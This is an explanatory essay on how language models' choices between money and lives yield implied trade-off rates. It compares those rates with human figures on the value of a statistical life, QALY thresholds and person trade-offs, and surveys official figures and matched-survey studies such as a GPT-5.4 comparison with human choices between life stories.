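# Comparing the trade-off rates of language models with human data on the value of statistical lives and person trade-offs

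## What is being compared: switch points, statistical lives, life years and numbers of people

Language models usually pick an option when a question sets money against lives, or some people's lives against other people's. Their picks imply a trade-off rate, which is how much of one good a chooser gives up for one unit of another, such as dollars per death prevented. Economists and health researchers have measured such rates in people for decades, because governments use them to set pollution limits and health services use them to decide which treatments to buy. There are several human rates to compare a model's with, because people have answered quite different questions about money, time and other people's lives. A model's answers may be close to the human figure on one question and far from it on another.

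Suppose a researcher tells a model that it manages a city's road budget, and asks whether to spend $1 million on crash barriers that will prevent one expected death. ("Expected" means on average. For example, the barriers might cut the risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, without anyone knowing whom they will save.) The model says yes. The researcher then raises the amount in steps, asking many times at each one because the model's answer can vary between runs. At $5 million the answer is nearly always yes, at $20 million it is nearly always no, and at $8 million the answers split evenly. The switch point, the amount at which a chooser is equally likely to pick either option, is therefore $8 million, which gives a trade-off rate of $8 million per death prevented. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real procedure.

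### Two ways to get a rate from choices

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) estimated switch points for everyday discomforts. Six models decided on behalf of a user whether to accept sums between €0.10 and €1,000, in 100 steps, for a discomfort such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The study fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to the yes and no answers and took the sum at which the curve crosses 0.5 as the price. For the extra hour's wait, the price ranged from €0.20 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sometimes there was no crossing. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, refused every sum up to €1,000 for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, so its price is known only to be more than €1,000. Likewise, the method could not give an exact price for a model that refused any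 sum of money in exchange for a death.

The other way is to vary several features at once and estimate how much each one counts. Economists call this a discrete choice experiment: a survey of repeated choices between options whose features vary. They give each option a score, its utility, and in the simplest case the score has two parts:

U = b_m × money + b_r × risk

Here money is what remains after paying, and risk is the number of expected deaths that remain. More money counts in an option's favour, so b_m is positive; more risk counts against it, so b_r is negative. The wider the gap in utility between two options, the more often the chooser picks the better one, along the same logistic curve as before. A gain in money exactly offsets a rise in risk when b_m × (change in money) + b_r × (change in risk) = 0. For one extra expected death, the money that offsets it is therefore

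trade-off rate = −b_r / b_m

If b_m is 0.5 per million dollars and b_r is −4 per expected death, the rate is 4 / 0.5, or $8 million per death. The switch point is also $8 million. Spending X million dollars on the barriers lowers utility by 0.5 × X, and letting the death happen lowers it by 4. These losses are equal when X = 8.

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, offer a real case with about the simplest arithmetic there is. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rank 13 driving routes that differed in cost, in travel time and in whether there were trucks on the road. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gave $7.92 per hour, against $6.02 to $10.56 in the human study that first used these routes, after adjustment for inflation. (The minus sign is missing because cost and time both count against a route.)

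The two methods give different results when a model leans toward an answer for reasons unrelated to the goods on offer. In the barrier example, adding a constant pull of 1 toward "spend" moves the switch point from $8 million to $10 million, but the coefficient ratio stays at 8 because the fit estimates the pull as a separate term. Such pulls are common. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user, and all three favoured one position on the list over the other, whatever the rooms were like.

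Random answers can leave the ratio of coefficients unchanged. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that if a fifth of human respondents' answers are pure chance, every coefficient shrinks by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. Randomness in a model's one-token answers also leaves the ratio unchanged. The model computes a score for every possible token (a word or a piece of one), then draws one with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is identical to the logit model economists use for human choices. Temperature divides both coefficients by the same number, so it drops out of the ratio. Researchers can read the scores directly from open-weight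 models, whose files anyone can download, but for closed models they must estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. The proof covers only one-token answers. When a model reasons at length before it answers, the reasoning is partly random too, and the logit formula becomes an approximation, as it is for people.

The ratio does not always give a usable price. In some of the smaller models that Reusens and colleagues tried, a higher price made the model more likely to choose a room, so any price computed from the ratio is meaningless. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheaper room every time, so no other feature had a weight to divide. The simple formula also assumes that a dollar counts the same at every level of wealth. Abdel Haq and colleagues used the logarithm of income instead, so their rates are shares of income, and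 the dollar value of a year of life rises with the income of the person living it.

### The value of a statistical life

The best-known human rate is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what a group pays for small cuts in its members' risk of death, divided by the number of deaths those cuts are expected to prevent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's $100 by the risk reduction of 0.00001 gives the same result. This is −b_r / b_m again, with the chooser's own money and own risk.

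The $10 million figure takes the rate at which people trade money for a tiny change in risk and multiplies it up to one whole death. None of these people agreed to pay $10 million, and hardly any of them could. EPA, whose standing guidance is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, warns that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old one brings to mind a mugger demanding your money or your life. This matters for models because asking one to put a price on a named person's survival is much closer to the mugger's demand than to valuing a small change in risk.

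Evidence for a VSL comes from stated preferences, which are valuations drawn from answers to hypothetical questions, like the $100 above, and revealed preferences, which are valuations drawn from real behaviour, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs or what families spend on smoke detectors. Economists often trust revealed preferences more, but Abdel Haq and colleagues give reasons not to do so automatically. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and hardly anyone weighs very small probabilities well.

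Research on language models uses the terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" differently from economics. In the protocol that *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes, a model's "stated" preferences are its answers to abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and its "revealed" preferences are its choices in written dilemmas. Economists would call both stated, because the dilemmas are hypothetical. A revealed preference in their sense would have to come from a model that spends real money or runs a real service.

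### Life years, health weights and numbers of people

A VSL is based on the number of deaths and does not account for how long the survivors go on to live, or in what health. Health economists wanted a unit that covers both, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Years of life are multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. Weights can fall below zero for conditions that respondents rate as worse than death, which leads to strange results. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose condition has a weight of −0.1. A free treatment that gives her ten more years counts as a loss of one QALY, however much she wants to live.

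The disability weight is the share of a healthy year that respondents judge lost by living a year in a given condition. It ranges from 0 for no loss to 1 for a state as bad as death, so a health weight of 0.8 corresponds to a disability weight of 0.2. Global estimates of the health lost to each disease depend on these weights.

One common way to get the weights is the time trade-off (TTO), which asks people how many years of their own life they would give up to live the rest in full health. *Trading people versus trading time* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a respondent who finds 50 years with paraplegia and 40 years in perfect health equally good, which gives paraplegia a weight of 40 / 50 = 0.8. The study's interviewers found this switch point by moving the number of healthy years back and forth until the respondent found it hard to choose. A person gives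 one answer at each step, but a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times and estimate the probability of each answer.

The person trade-off, or PTO, asks how many people helped in one way are as good as a given number helped in another way. If a respondent judges that curing 100 people of some condition is as good as saving 10 people from death, then 100 cures are worth 10 lives, and the condition's disability weight w follows from

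100 × w = 10 × 1, so w = 0.1

This assumes that the people saved return to full health and that everyone involved has about as many years ahead. In theory, the TTO and the PTO should agree. Someone who gives paraplegia a health weight of 0.8 in a TTO should find curing 500 people of it as good as saving 100 lives, since 100 / 500 is 0.2, or 1 − 0.8. In interviews, people's answers often differ from this. The search for a switch point is also harder in a PTO because the number of people has no upper limit, while time in a TTO stops at 50 years. When respondents could not name a number, Damschroder and colleagues started the search at 6 billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

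A PTO can also compare lives directly with lives. It then gives an exchange rate, which is the number of people in one group that a chooser treats as equal to one person in another. The 0.8 above would imply that saving 125 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 people without it, although the public's actual answers value the two groups almost equally. Researchers usually need one more step to get such rates for models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) have models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fit a utility to each outcome and divide one utility by another. The models' choices fix only the differences between utilities, so the researchers have to decide where zero lies. For example, utilities of 2 and 1 give a ratio of 2. Adding 1 to both leaves every predicted choice the same but lowers the ratio to 1.5. Trhlik and colleagues set zero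 at "no change", which is a sensible convention, but −b_r / b_m does not depend on where zero is set.

### Whose life, and who answers

| Measure | What the chooser trades | Whose life is at stake | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Own money for a small cut in risk | Usually the chooser's own | Workers and buyers, or people in surveys |
| Time trade-off (health weights for QALYs) | Years of life for better health | Usually the chooser's own | Mostly the general public, sometimes patients |
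| Person trade-off | Help for one group against help for another | Other people's | People who answer as if they were planners |

The differences in the last column affect the numbers a great deal. Schneider reports that the British set of health weights, based on the views of the general public, gives 84 of its 243 health states a weight below zero. The Swedish set comes from about 45,000 people who valued the state they were in at the time, and its lowest weight is 0.34. The source of disability weights has also changed. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts supplied the first large global set in the 1990s, and later versions draw on more than 60,000 members of the public.

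The third column matters at least as much, because a preference about one's own life does not carry over to decisions about someone else's. Schneider points out that some people would rather be dead than bedridden, but would object if a health service used their answer to deny treatment to others who are bedridden.

The barriers case fits none of the three rows. The model's answer has the units of a VSL, dollars per death prevented, but the money belongs to the city, the lives belong to strangers, and the model neither pays nor runs the risk. In that respect, its position resembles that of the PTO respondents whom Damschroder and colleagues asked to imagine sitting on a panel of experts. A baseline is the human figure or rule with which one compares a model's rate, and here it is not obvious which baseline to use or what purpose it should serve. Reusens and colleagues compare their models'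 hotel prices with those of human guests only to give a sense of scale, and say that a deviation does not indicate an error, while others want a standard by which a model's answers can be judged wrong.

Views differ on what a model's trade-off rates should be compared with. One view keeps the units and compares the rates with the money values that people and governments put on a risk of death. A second sets published figures aside and uses a matched survey, in which people and the model answer the same choice questions. A third holds that the rates should be compared with person trade-off data if the model is deciding about others. A fourth rejects every survey as the standard, because one person's life counts as much as another's whatever respondents answer. A fifth holds that there is nothing to compare yet, because a model's rates still vary too much with the wording and the task.

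## The first view: compare with the money that people and governments put on a risk of death

When a model advises a city on road safety, or a family on whether to buy a smoke detector, the money and the lives usually belong to the same people. The first view holds that the model should therefore weigh money against risk roughly as those people do. A much lower value on preventing a death would leave them exposed to dangers they would have paid to remove, and a much higher one would take money they wanted for rent, schools or food. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, base benefit-cost analysis on respect for individual preferences, and people can reasonably expect the same respect from an adviser.

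Government figures are also a useful comparison because agencies publish them, take criticism from outside reviewers and answer to courts and legislators. A model's figure gets none of this scrutiny, so anyone who deploys a model whose figure is far from the official one should be able to explain why. Using a common figure also prevents more deaths for the same money. If one office pays $20 million to prevent a death while another turns down projects that would prevent one for $2 million, moving $20 million from the first office to the second prevents ten deaths instead of one.

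### How economists get a VSL from pay and from surveys

Much of the evidence comes from wages. Economists take a large survey of workers, attach to each worker the rate of fatal injuries in that occupation and industry, and fit a regression such as

ln(wage) = a + b × risk + c × (schooling, experience, region and so on) + error

Because the left side is the natural logarithm of the wage, b × risk is roughly the percentage that danger adds to pay among workers who are alike in the other listed respects. If risk is the yearly chance of a fatal accident, then

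VSL = b × yearly pay

Suppose that workers with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident earn 2% more than similar workers. Then b is 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, and at $45,000 a year the VSL is $9 million. The 2021 revision of *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity* (Dupuy and Galichon, 2015) reports a VSL of $9.7 million from a regression of this kind on US data for 2017. Economists also look at what people pay for safer cars or bicycle helmets, holding the product's other features fixed.

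Surveys ask directly. In the format called contingent valuation, a questionnaire describes a risk, for example 5 deaths a year among 10,000 people, and asks whether the respondent would pay a stated sum to bring it down to 4. Different respondents see different sums, and economists fit a curve to the answers:

Pr(yes at price t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

The curve crosses one half at t = α / β, which is the group's switch point. Dividing the switch point by the size of the risk cut gives the VSL, so a switch point of $700 for a cut of 1 in 10,000 gives a VSL of $7 million. In the discrete choice experiment, the ratio of coefficients gives the same quantity.

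The largest recent meta-analysis of this evidence comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* pools 2,449 estimates from 156 studies published since 2009 and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The mean value of a statistical life is $5.5 million in 2022 dollars (95% confidence interval $3.7 million to $7.2 million).

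Stated-preference studies average $5.1 million and revealed-preference studies $5.7 million, which the OECD takes as a sign that the two approaches measure the same thing. Methods within each approach agree less. Among revealed-preference studies, those based on wages average $8.4 million and those based on consumer purchases $3.5 million. Among stated-preference studies, choice experiments average $6.5 million and contingent valuation $4.2 million. So the overall averages match partly because high and low estimates cancel out within each approach.

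### The figures that official bodies use

The $5.5 million is an average over 156 studies, 113 of them from rich countries. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* therefore adjusts each average for income. It multiplies the world average by the ratio of income per head in the world to income per head in the countries studied, which lowers $5.5 million to $2.7 million. This implies a ratio of about 0.49, so the average person in the world has roughly half the income per head of the average country in the sample. The adjustment gives populous poorer countries more weight than the raw average does, because it counts them by population rather than by their few studies. It changes the average for the OECD's own members very little and raises the United States average from $7.2 million to $8.5 million.

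US agencies use higher numbers. EPA uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars when adjusted only for consumer price inflation. It applies this figure to everyone regardless of age or income, which some people also support on the ethical ground that all lives count equally. For 2024, the Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million and the health department uses $13.4 million. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) start from the health department's figure to estimate values for 182 countries. They describe these estimates as interim and say that nobody should cite the methods as a recommendation of the World Health Organization (WHO), where Pega works.

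| Body | Figure per expected death | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, standing guidance | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| US Department of Transportation | $13.7 million | 2024 |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $13.4 million | 2024 |
| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD, for its member countries | $7.1 million | 2022 |
| OECD, for the world | $2.7 million | 2022 |
| Pega and colleagues, for the world | 3.76 million international dollars | 2024 |

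(An international dollar buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States.)

The choice of studies may explain part of the gap between the OECD's figure for the United States and the agencies' own figures. EPA's guidance figure comes from 26 studies, 21 of them wage studies, while the OECD's data include consumer-purchase studies, which tend to give low values. Official figures also change when methods change. The OECD's 2012 recommendation for its members, adjusted to 2022 for inflation and income growth, would be $4.6 million, while its current recommendation is $7.1 million.

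To carry a VSL from one country to another, Pega and colleagues use

V_target = V_reference × (income_target / income_reference)^e

where income is per head and e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With e = 1, the VSL is a fixed multiple of income. The US figure of $13,429,139 divided by a US income of $85,980 gives a multiple of 156.

For a country with an income of 2,300 international dollars per person, about the average for low-income countries, an elasticity (e) of 1 gives V = 13,429,139 × (2,300 / 85,980) ≈ 359,000. If e is 1.5, which Pega and colleagues try as an alternative for low-income countries, V is about 59,000. Raising the elasticity by 0.5 therefore cuts V by a factor of six, and there is little evidence from poor countries on what the elasticity should be. The OECD's two named examples each change by less than a factor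 of two. Luxembourg's value is $19.2 million with an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million with 0.5, and Tanzania's is $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5.

Taken literally, the first view implies that a model should recommend spending 80 times as much per death prevented in Luxembourg as in Tanzania. This is the view's most uncomfortable consequence for a model that people use all over the world. The argument for such a difference is strongest when the people at risk pay for the safety themselves. At the US figure, a cut of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death is worth $1,343, which is 58% of a year's income in the low-income country above. A family there that spent this much would go hungry for a small gain in safety.

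The argument fails when somebody else pays, such as a foreign donor choosing between clinics in two countries, because the family's budget no longer limits what can be spent. Even the OECD, which by default uses a different value for each country, allows a single value where a group of countries decides together, as in the EU, or where a policy such as pollution control affects several countries. Pega and colleagues also say that analysts must report who gains and who pays alongside the totals.

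### EPA's decision of January 2026

The first view relies on accountable bodies, and EPA, one of the most important of them, has changed its practice. In January 2026 it published an economic analysis of new limits for stationary combustion turbines, a type of power-plant engine. The analysis gave a dollar value to the industry's costs but not to the health benefits of reducing fine particle pollution (PM2.5) and ozone. In earlier rules, avoided deaths from these two pollutants had made up most of the benefits of all federal regulation. In 2024, for instance, EPA estimated that a tighter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and return as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent.

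Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, set out the agency's reasons and respond to them. Both are economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, and Hubbell used to run EPA's work on the benefits of clean air, so they are defending methods they helped to build.

EPA's main reason is uncertainty. It says its past analyses described uncertainty poorly and that single best estimates led the public to think the agency knew more than it did. It will count tonnes of emissions but not estimate the benefits in dollars "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA has published confidence ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, under repeated outside review. They also point out that costs are uncertain. The turbine analysis has six lines on uncertainty in costs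 but still gives the cost figures.

EPA also doubts that there is much benefit in cleaning air that already meets the national standard. The economists answer that the standard is a policy choice and that studies find no level below which particles stop killing. They answer the objection that a rule aimed at one pollutant should get no credit for reducing another by citing the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974, which Congress passed to save fuel and which also saved lives.

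Nearly all of this dispute is about how many deaths the pollution causes, not the dollar value of a death. EPA's guidance page, updated later the same month, still gives $7.4 million. A model that puts $11 million on an expected death is therefore in line with the agency's stated value, but not with its current practice for these two pollutants, which is to leave the deaths out of the dollar comparison. Official practice had changed before. The first Trump administration left particle benefits out of its analysis of a rule on mercury from power stations, and the Biden administration restored the usual methods. Anyone who uses "what accountable bodies do" as a baseline has to say which year's practice they mean, or else appeal to the published guidance and the research behind it. I expect most defenders of the view to rely on the guidance and research.

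### Money per year of healthy life

Health services usually set a limit on what they will pay per QALY and rarely use a VSL. The limits are low by comparison. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for two decades. In December 2025, alongside a trade agreement with the United States on medicines, it announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000.

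When surveys ask people to value a QALY directly, their answers fall both below and above that range. Ryen and Svensson (2015) collected 24 such studies and found a mean of about €74,000 and a median of about €24,000, after trimming extreme values. The amounts depended on the size of the health gain offered, and people were willing to pay more for longer life than for better health.

A VSL can also be converted into a value for a year of life by spreading it over a person's remaining years and giving later years less weight. Hammitt and Tuncel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, found an average of about $500,000 per year, more than ten times the NICE limit.

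The same death can therefore have very different prices. If a person would otherwise live 40 more years in full health, NICE's discount rate of 3.5% a year reduces those years to about 21. At £30,000 each, they are worth £640,000, or about $830,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The OECD's VSL for the United States is $8.5 million, about ten times as much. For a person with 10 years left, the NICE method gives about $320,000 and the VSL is still $8.5 million, about 26 times as much.

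Counting life years narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) values a COVID death at $10.63 million using the population's average VSL, and at $4.47 million using a constant value for each year of life lost. The second figure is lower because most of the people who died were old.

A VSL is based on what people would pay from their own pockets to reduce a risk of death, whereas a cost-per-QALY limit protects a fixed budget, because money that a health service spends on one drug can't be spent on other patients. If a model used $8.5 million per death to advise an English hospital, following its advice would exhaust the hospital's budget. If it used $830,000 to advise a US highway agency, the agency would leave dangerous junctions unrepaired that drivers would have paid to fix. Both numbers are compatible with the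 first view, but only if each is tied to the kind of budget the model is advising on.

### How far to trust the human figures

Peter Dorman, an economist, has argued since the 1990s that extra pay for danger is largely an artefact. Dangerous jobs cluster in certain industries, and pay differs between industries for reasons unrelated to danger. When a regression controls for industry, much of the premium disappears, and some dangerous non-union jobs pay less than safe ones. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the same criticism of a newspaper article that repeated the textbook account of extra pay for danger.

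Other critics find errors in the opposite direction. Payson, Dwyer and Payson, in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that employers who must pay extra for danger hire fewer people, so the pay gap in the data is smaller than the sum workers actually require. They also doubt that workers can demand the right premium for risks that regulators hire epidemiologists to discover. They add that if wages fully compensated for danger, workers would have no reason to care whether the government made their jobs safer, because their pay would fall to match.

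Better methods give lower estimates of the VSL from wages, but the estimates remain in the millions of dollars. Dupuy and Galichon modelled how workers are matched to jobs, because people who take risky work differ from those who avoid it. Their VSL fell from $9.7 million to $6.3 million, though the difference is not statistically significant. In the OECD's data, studies that use the US census of fatal workplace injuries, a careful count of deaths by job, average $5.3 million, against $9.9 million for other studies of real behaviour. The strongest reply to Dorman is that surveys, which do not rely on wages, also give about $5 million.

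Publication bias can distort both kinds of study. Researchers and journals may prefer results that show people clearly paying for safety, so low and negative estimates go unpublished. If imprecise studies report the largest values, that is one sign of this bias. The OECD cites work by Doucouliagos and colleagues in which correcting for the bias cuts the average from wage studies by 70 to 80%, and work by Masterman and Viscusi in which it cuts the average from surveys by 90%. The first correction would bring the OECD's $8.4 million for wage studies down to around $2 million.

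The OECD made no such correction, on the grounds that the tests need standard errors that many studies do not report, that survey analysts often use statistical models that rule out negative answers, and that no official guidance makes the adjustment. It did search for working papers and theses as well as journal articles, and it kept negative estimates. Pega and colleagues describe bias-corrected values for the United States as broadly consistent with the agencies' figures. The disagreement is unresolved, and the choice of whether to correct changes the estimates by a factor of four or five.

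Surveys have their own weakness, because the estimate depends on the size of the risk reduction in the question. In theory, a person should pay nearly five times as much for a reduction five times as large, as long as the sums are small relative to income, but many respondents offer only a little more. Suppose someone would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and $150 to reduce it by 5 in 100,000. The first answer gives a VSL of $10 million and the second gives $3 million.

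Clearer questions make people's answers more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. In Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), respondents who saw the risk as a field of dots gave amounts nearly proportional to the reduction, while those who saw no picture gave almost the same amount for a large reduction as for a small one. In the OECD's data, surveys that report checking for this sensitivity average $6.0 million per statistical life and the rest average $3.7 million, so excluding the surveys that report no check would raise the human figure.

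Answers also change over time. The OECD mentions a survey in China that researchers repeated after 11 years. The VSL had risen 25-fold, much faster than incomes.

A careful reader could therefore defend any figure from about $2 million to $14 million for a death in the United States. We can still use this comparison to identify a model with an implausible value, such as $50,000 or $500 million, but not to decide between a model at $5 million and one at $10 million.

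### The study that nobody has done

No published study seems to have put the standard small-risk VSL questions to a language model, but some have tested how models price other things. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's value of travel time fell within the human range. Models' prices for pain varied widely. For a stimulus at half the user's pain tolerance, four of the six models that Cedro and colleagues tested began to accept payment at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o began to accept at almost €150.

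The closest template is a survey about clean water. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) took a published questionnaire in which US households vote on a yearly tax for cleaner rivers and lakes, and had six models advise a family of four how to vote. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, the family's income, and the size of the improvement, and ran each setting ten times. Then they checked, as economists do with people, whether support falls as the tax rises and whether the value placed on the improvement grows with its size and with income.

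Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at the first step because it voted yes in all 600 runs of the opening round, even for a $3,000 tax on an income of $75,000, and so had no switch point to compare. Yet in an earlier round, when Alexander and Kling asked it for the most a family with an income of $100,000 should pay, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check for which there was enough data. Their values averaged about four and six times the human values, respectively. They also rose at least in proportion to income, whereas people's values for such goods usually rise much more slowly.

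A VSL version would keep the adviser's role and change the good. The model would advise a person with a stated income on whether to buy, say, a device that lowers that person's own chance of dying this year from 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Several details would need care:

- The size of the cut has to vary, because this is where human surveys go wrong. At a VSL of $8.5 million, cuts of 1, 2 and 5 in 10,000 are worth $850, $1,700 and $4,250. A model whose switch points were $850 and $1,000 for the smallest and largest cuts would have a VSL of $8.5 million on one question and $2 million on the other.
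- Prices should run high enough for every model to say no. Many of Alexander and Kling's comparisons went unscored because support was still at half or more at $3,000.
- The order of "yes" and "no" should alternate, which they had not yet tried, and more runs are better. With ten runs the standard error of an even split is about 0.15, and with a hundred it is 0.05.
- The same risk should appear in a second role, with the model advising a city of 100,000 residents on a project that gives each of them the same cut. Dividing the city's switch point by the number of expected deaths should give about the same VSL as the personal question.

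A harder problem is that models are trained on the VSL literature, so one could multiply a remembered $7.4 million by the risk and give the result as its advice. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of their water-quality scale to make recall less likely. Recall is less of a flaw under the first view, which holds that a model should apply the official figure. But the model should also apply it when the question doesn't resemble a textbook problem, and should adjust it for inflation.

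If the newest models overvalued safety as much as they overvalued clean water, their implied value per death would be four to six times the OECD's US figure, or $34 million to $51 million. That is well above every official value.

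## The second view: put the same questions to people and to the model

The newest models' high values for clean water may have little to do with the models. Alexander and Kling took their human figures from households voting on a tax they would pay themselves, whereas their models later advised an invented family. Comparisons with a published VSL have the same weakness, because human estimates vary so much with method, country and year. A gap between a model and a published figure therefore reflects differences in wording, date and population as well as anything peculiar to the model.

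The second view's remedy is a matched survey, in which people and the model answer the same choice questions. Any odd wording then affects both sides, and researchers don't have to pick one published value out of dozens, because the human answers are the baseline. Every new question requires a new sample of people. A matched survey can show whether the model's answers differ from people's, but not whether people's answers are wise.

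### Choosing between two completed lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the fullest matched survey on money and length of life. By early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, a research assistant had written 28 short biographies of fictional Americans, half of them women. Each biography covers a whole life in three to five paragraphs, including work, family, hobbies, household income and cause of death. In a sample pair that the researchers published but did not use in the survey, Ryan is a pastor who lives with his wife on a joint income of $124,000, fails to adopt a child and dies of cancer at 79. Mia tours with her brothers' folk band on $83,000 a year, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73.

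A computer then varied parts of each story at random. It drew the age at death from 60 to 90, and the yearly income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a level typical of the occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, it added a sentence to one story about hardship at work, such as quarrels in the band. In a quarter of the pairs, it added a remark to one story that the person had been in good health before the final illness. Because these details are random, they are unrelated to whatever else makes a story attractive, so researchers can estimate each one's effect on people's choices separately.

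The human respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. In March and April 2025, each read six pairs and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" About four weeks later, most of them read six more pairs, one of which repeated a pair from the first round. The economists dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair or who failed checks for AI use, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They weighted the remaining respondents to match the US adult population by age, gender, race, education and income.

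OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the same pairs about a year later. Its instructions began "You are an adult American, over 18 years old", and it had to reply with A or B. In one version it answered with a single token, and in the other it reasoned first. The test conditions were similar but not identical, because people read six pairs in a row and could forget details, while the model received each pair separately.

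The stories deliberately contain no probabilities. A VSL depends on how people weigh tiny changes in risk, which they do badly. In the registration of the human study, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra et al., 2025), the economists list avoiding very small probabilities among the method's benefits. A respondent can choose between dying at 73 and dying at 79 without doing any arithmetic. However, the method only prices extra years at the end of a fairly long life, so it doesn't show how people value avoiding a death at 30.

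### How often the model picks what a person picks

Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. The correlation between their choices, which is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, was 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. It agreed with people about 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36).

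That result is less impressive than it looks. People answer partly at random and disagree with one another, so a model would beat a randomly chosen person just by always giving the most common answer. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore split the correlations into noise, disagreement and accuracy.

The repeated pairs give the noise. After four weeks, people picked the same life again 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Suppose that someone answers at random with probability v and otherwise gives a settled preference. The two answers are related only if neither was random, which happens with probability (1 − v)², so

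(1 − v)² = 0.49, and v = 0.30

People answered as if they were choosing at random 30% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 did so 9% of the time when it answered directly and 6% of the time after reasoning.

Two strangers' answers are no noisier than one person's answers to the same question asked twice, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.22 must come from real disagreement. Under an assumption about how opinion is spread across pairs, the drop implies that in the average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one of the two lives and 20% prefer the other.

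The last factor is accuracy, or how often the model would side with the majority if its answers had no noise. A model with perfect accuracy, but as noisy as GPT-5.4 with direct answers, would have a correlation of 0.38 with a randomly chosen person. GPT-5.4's actual correlation is 0.33, or 86% of that. When it reasons first, the share is 92%. The calculation assumes the model guesses at random on the remaining pairs and gets half of them right, so these shares correspond to accuracies of about 93% and 96%. The standard errors on the shares are about 12 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a share of 100% but also with one of 70%.

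### The trade-off rates

A model could agree with most people on most pairs and still give length of life far too much weight relative to income. To find the weights, the economists regressed the choices on the differences between the two stories in log income, log age at death, the presence of a hardship sentence, and other features. The table shows how strongly GPT-5.4's choices responded to each difference, with the human response set to 1.

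| Difference between the stories | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Age at death | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Position (shown first) | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

Because the human weights are all 1, dividing the model's weight on a good by its weight on income gives its trade-off rate as a multiple of the human rate:

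- length of life, direct answers: 1.84 / 1.27 ≈ 1.45
- length of life, after reasoning: 2.02 / 0.89 ≈ 2.3
- hardship at work, direct answers: 0.87 / 1.27 ≈ 0.69
- hardship at work, after reasoning: 1.56 / 0.89 ≈ 1.75

When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, it gave up about 45% more income than people did for the same extension of life, and about 31% less to avoid hardship at work. Both gaps could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the life-extension gap runs from 2% below the human value to 91% above it. When the model reasoned before answering, that interval ran from 39% to 214% above the human value, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

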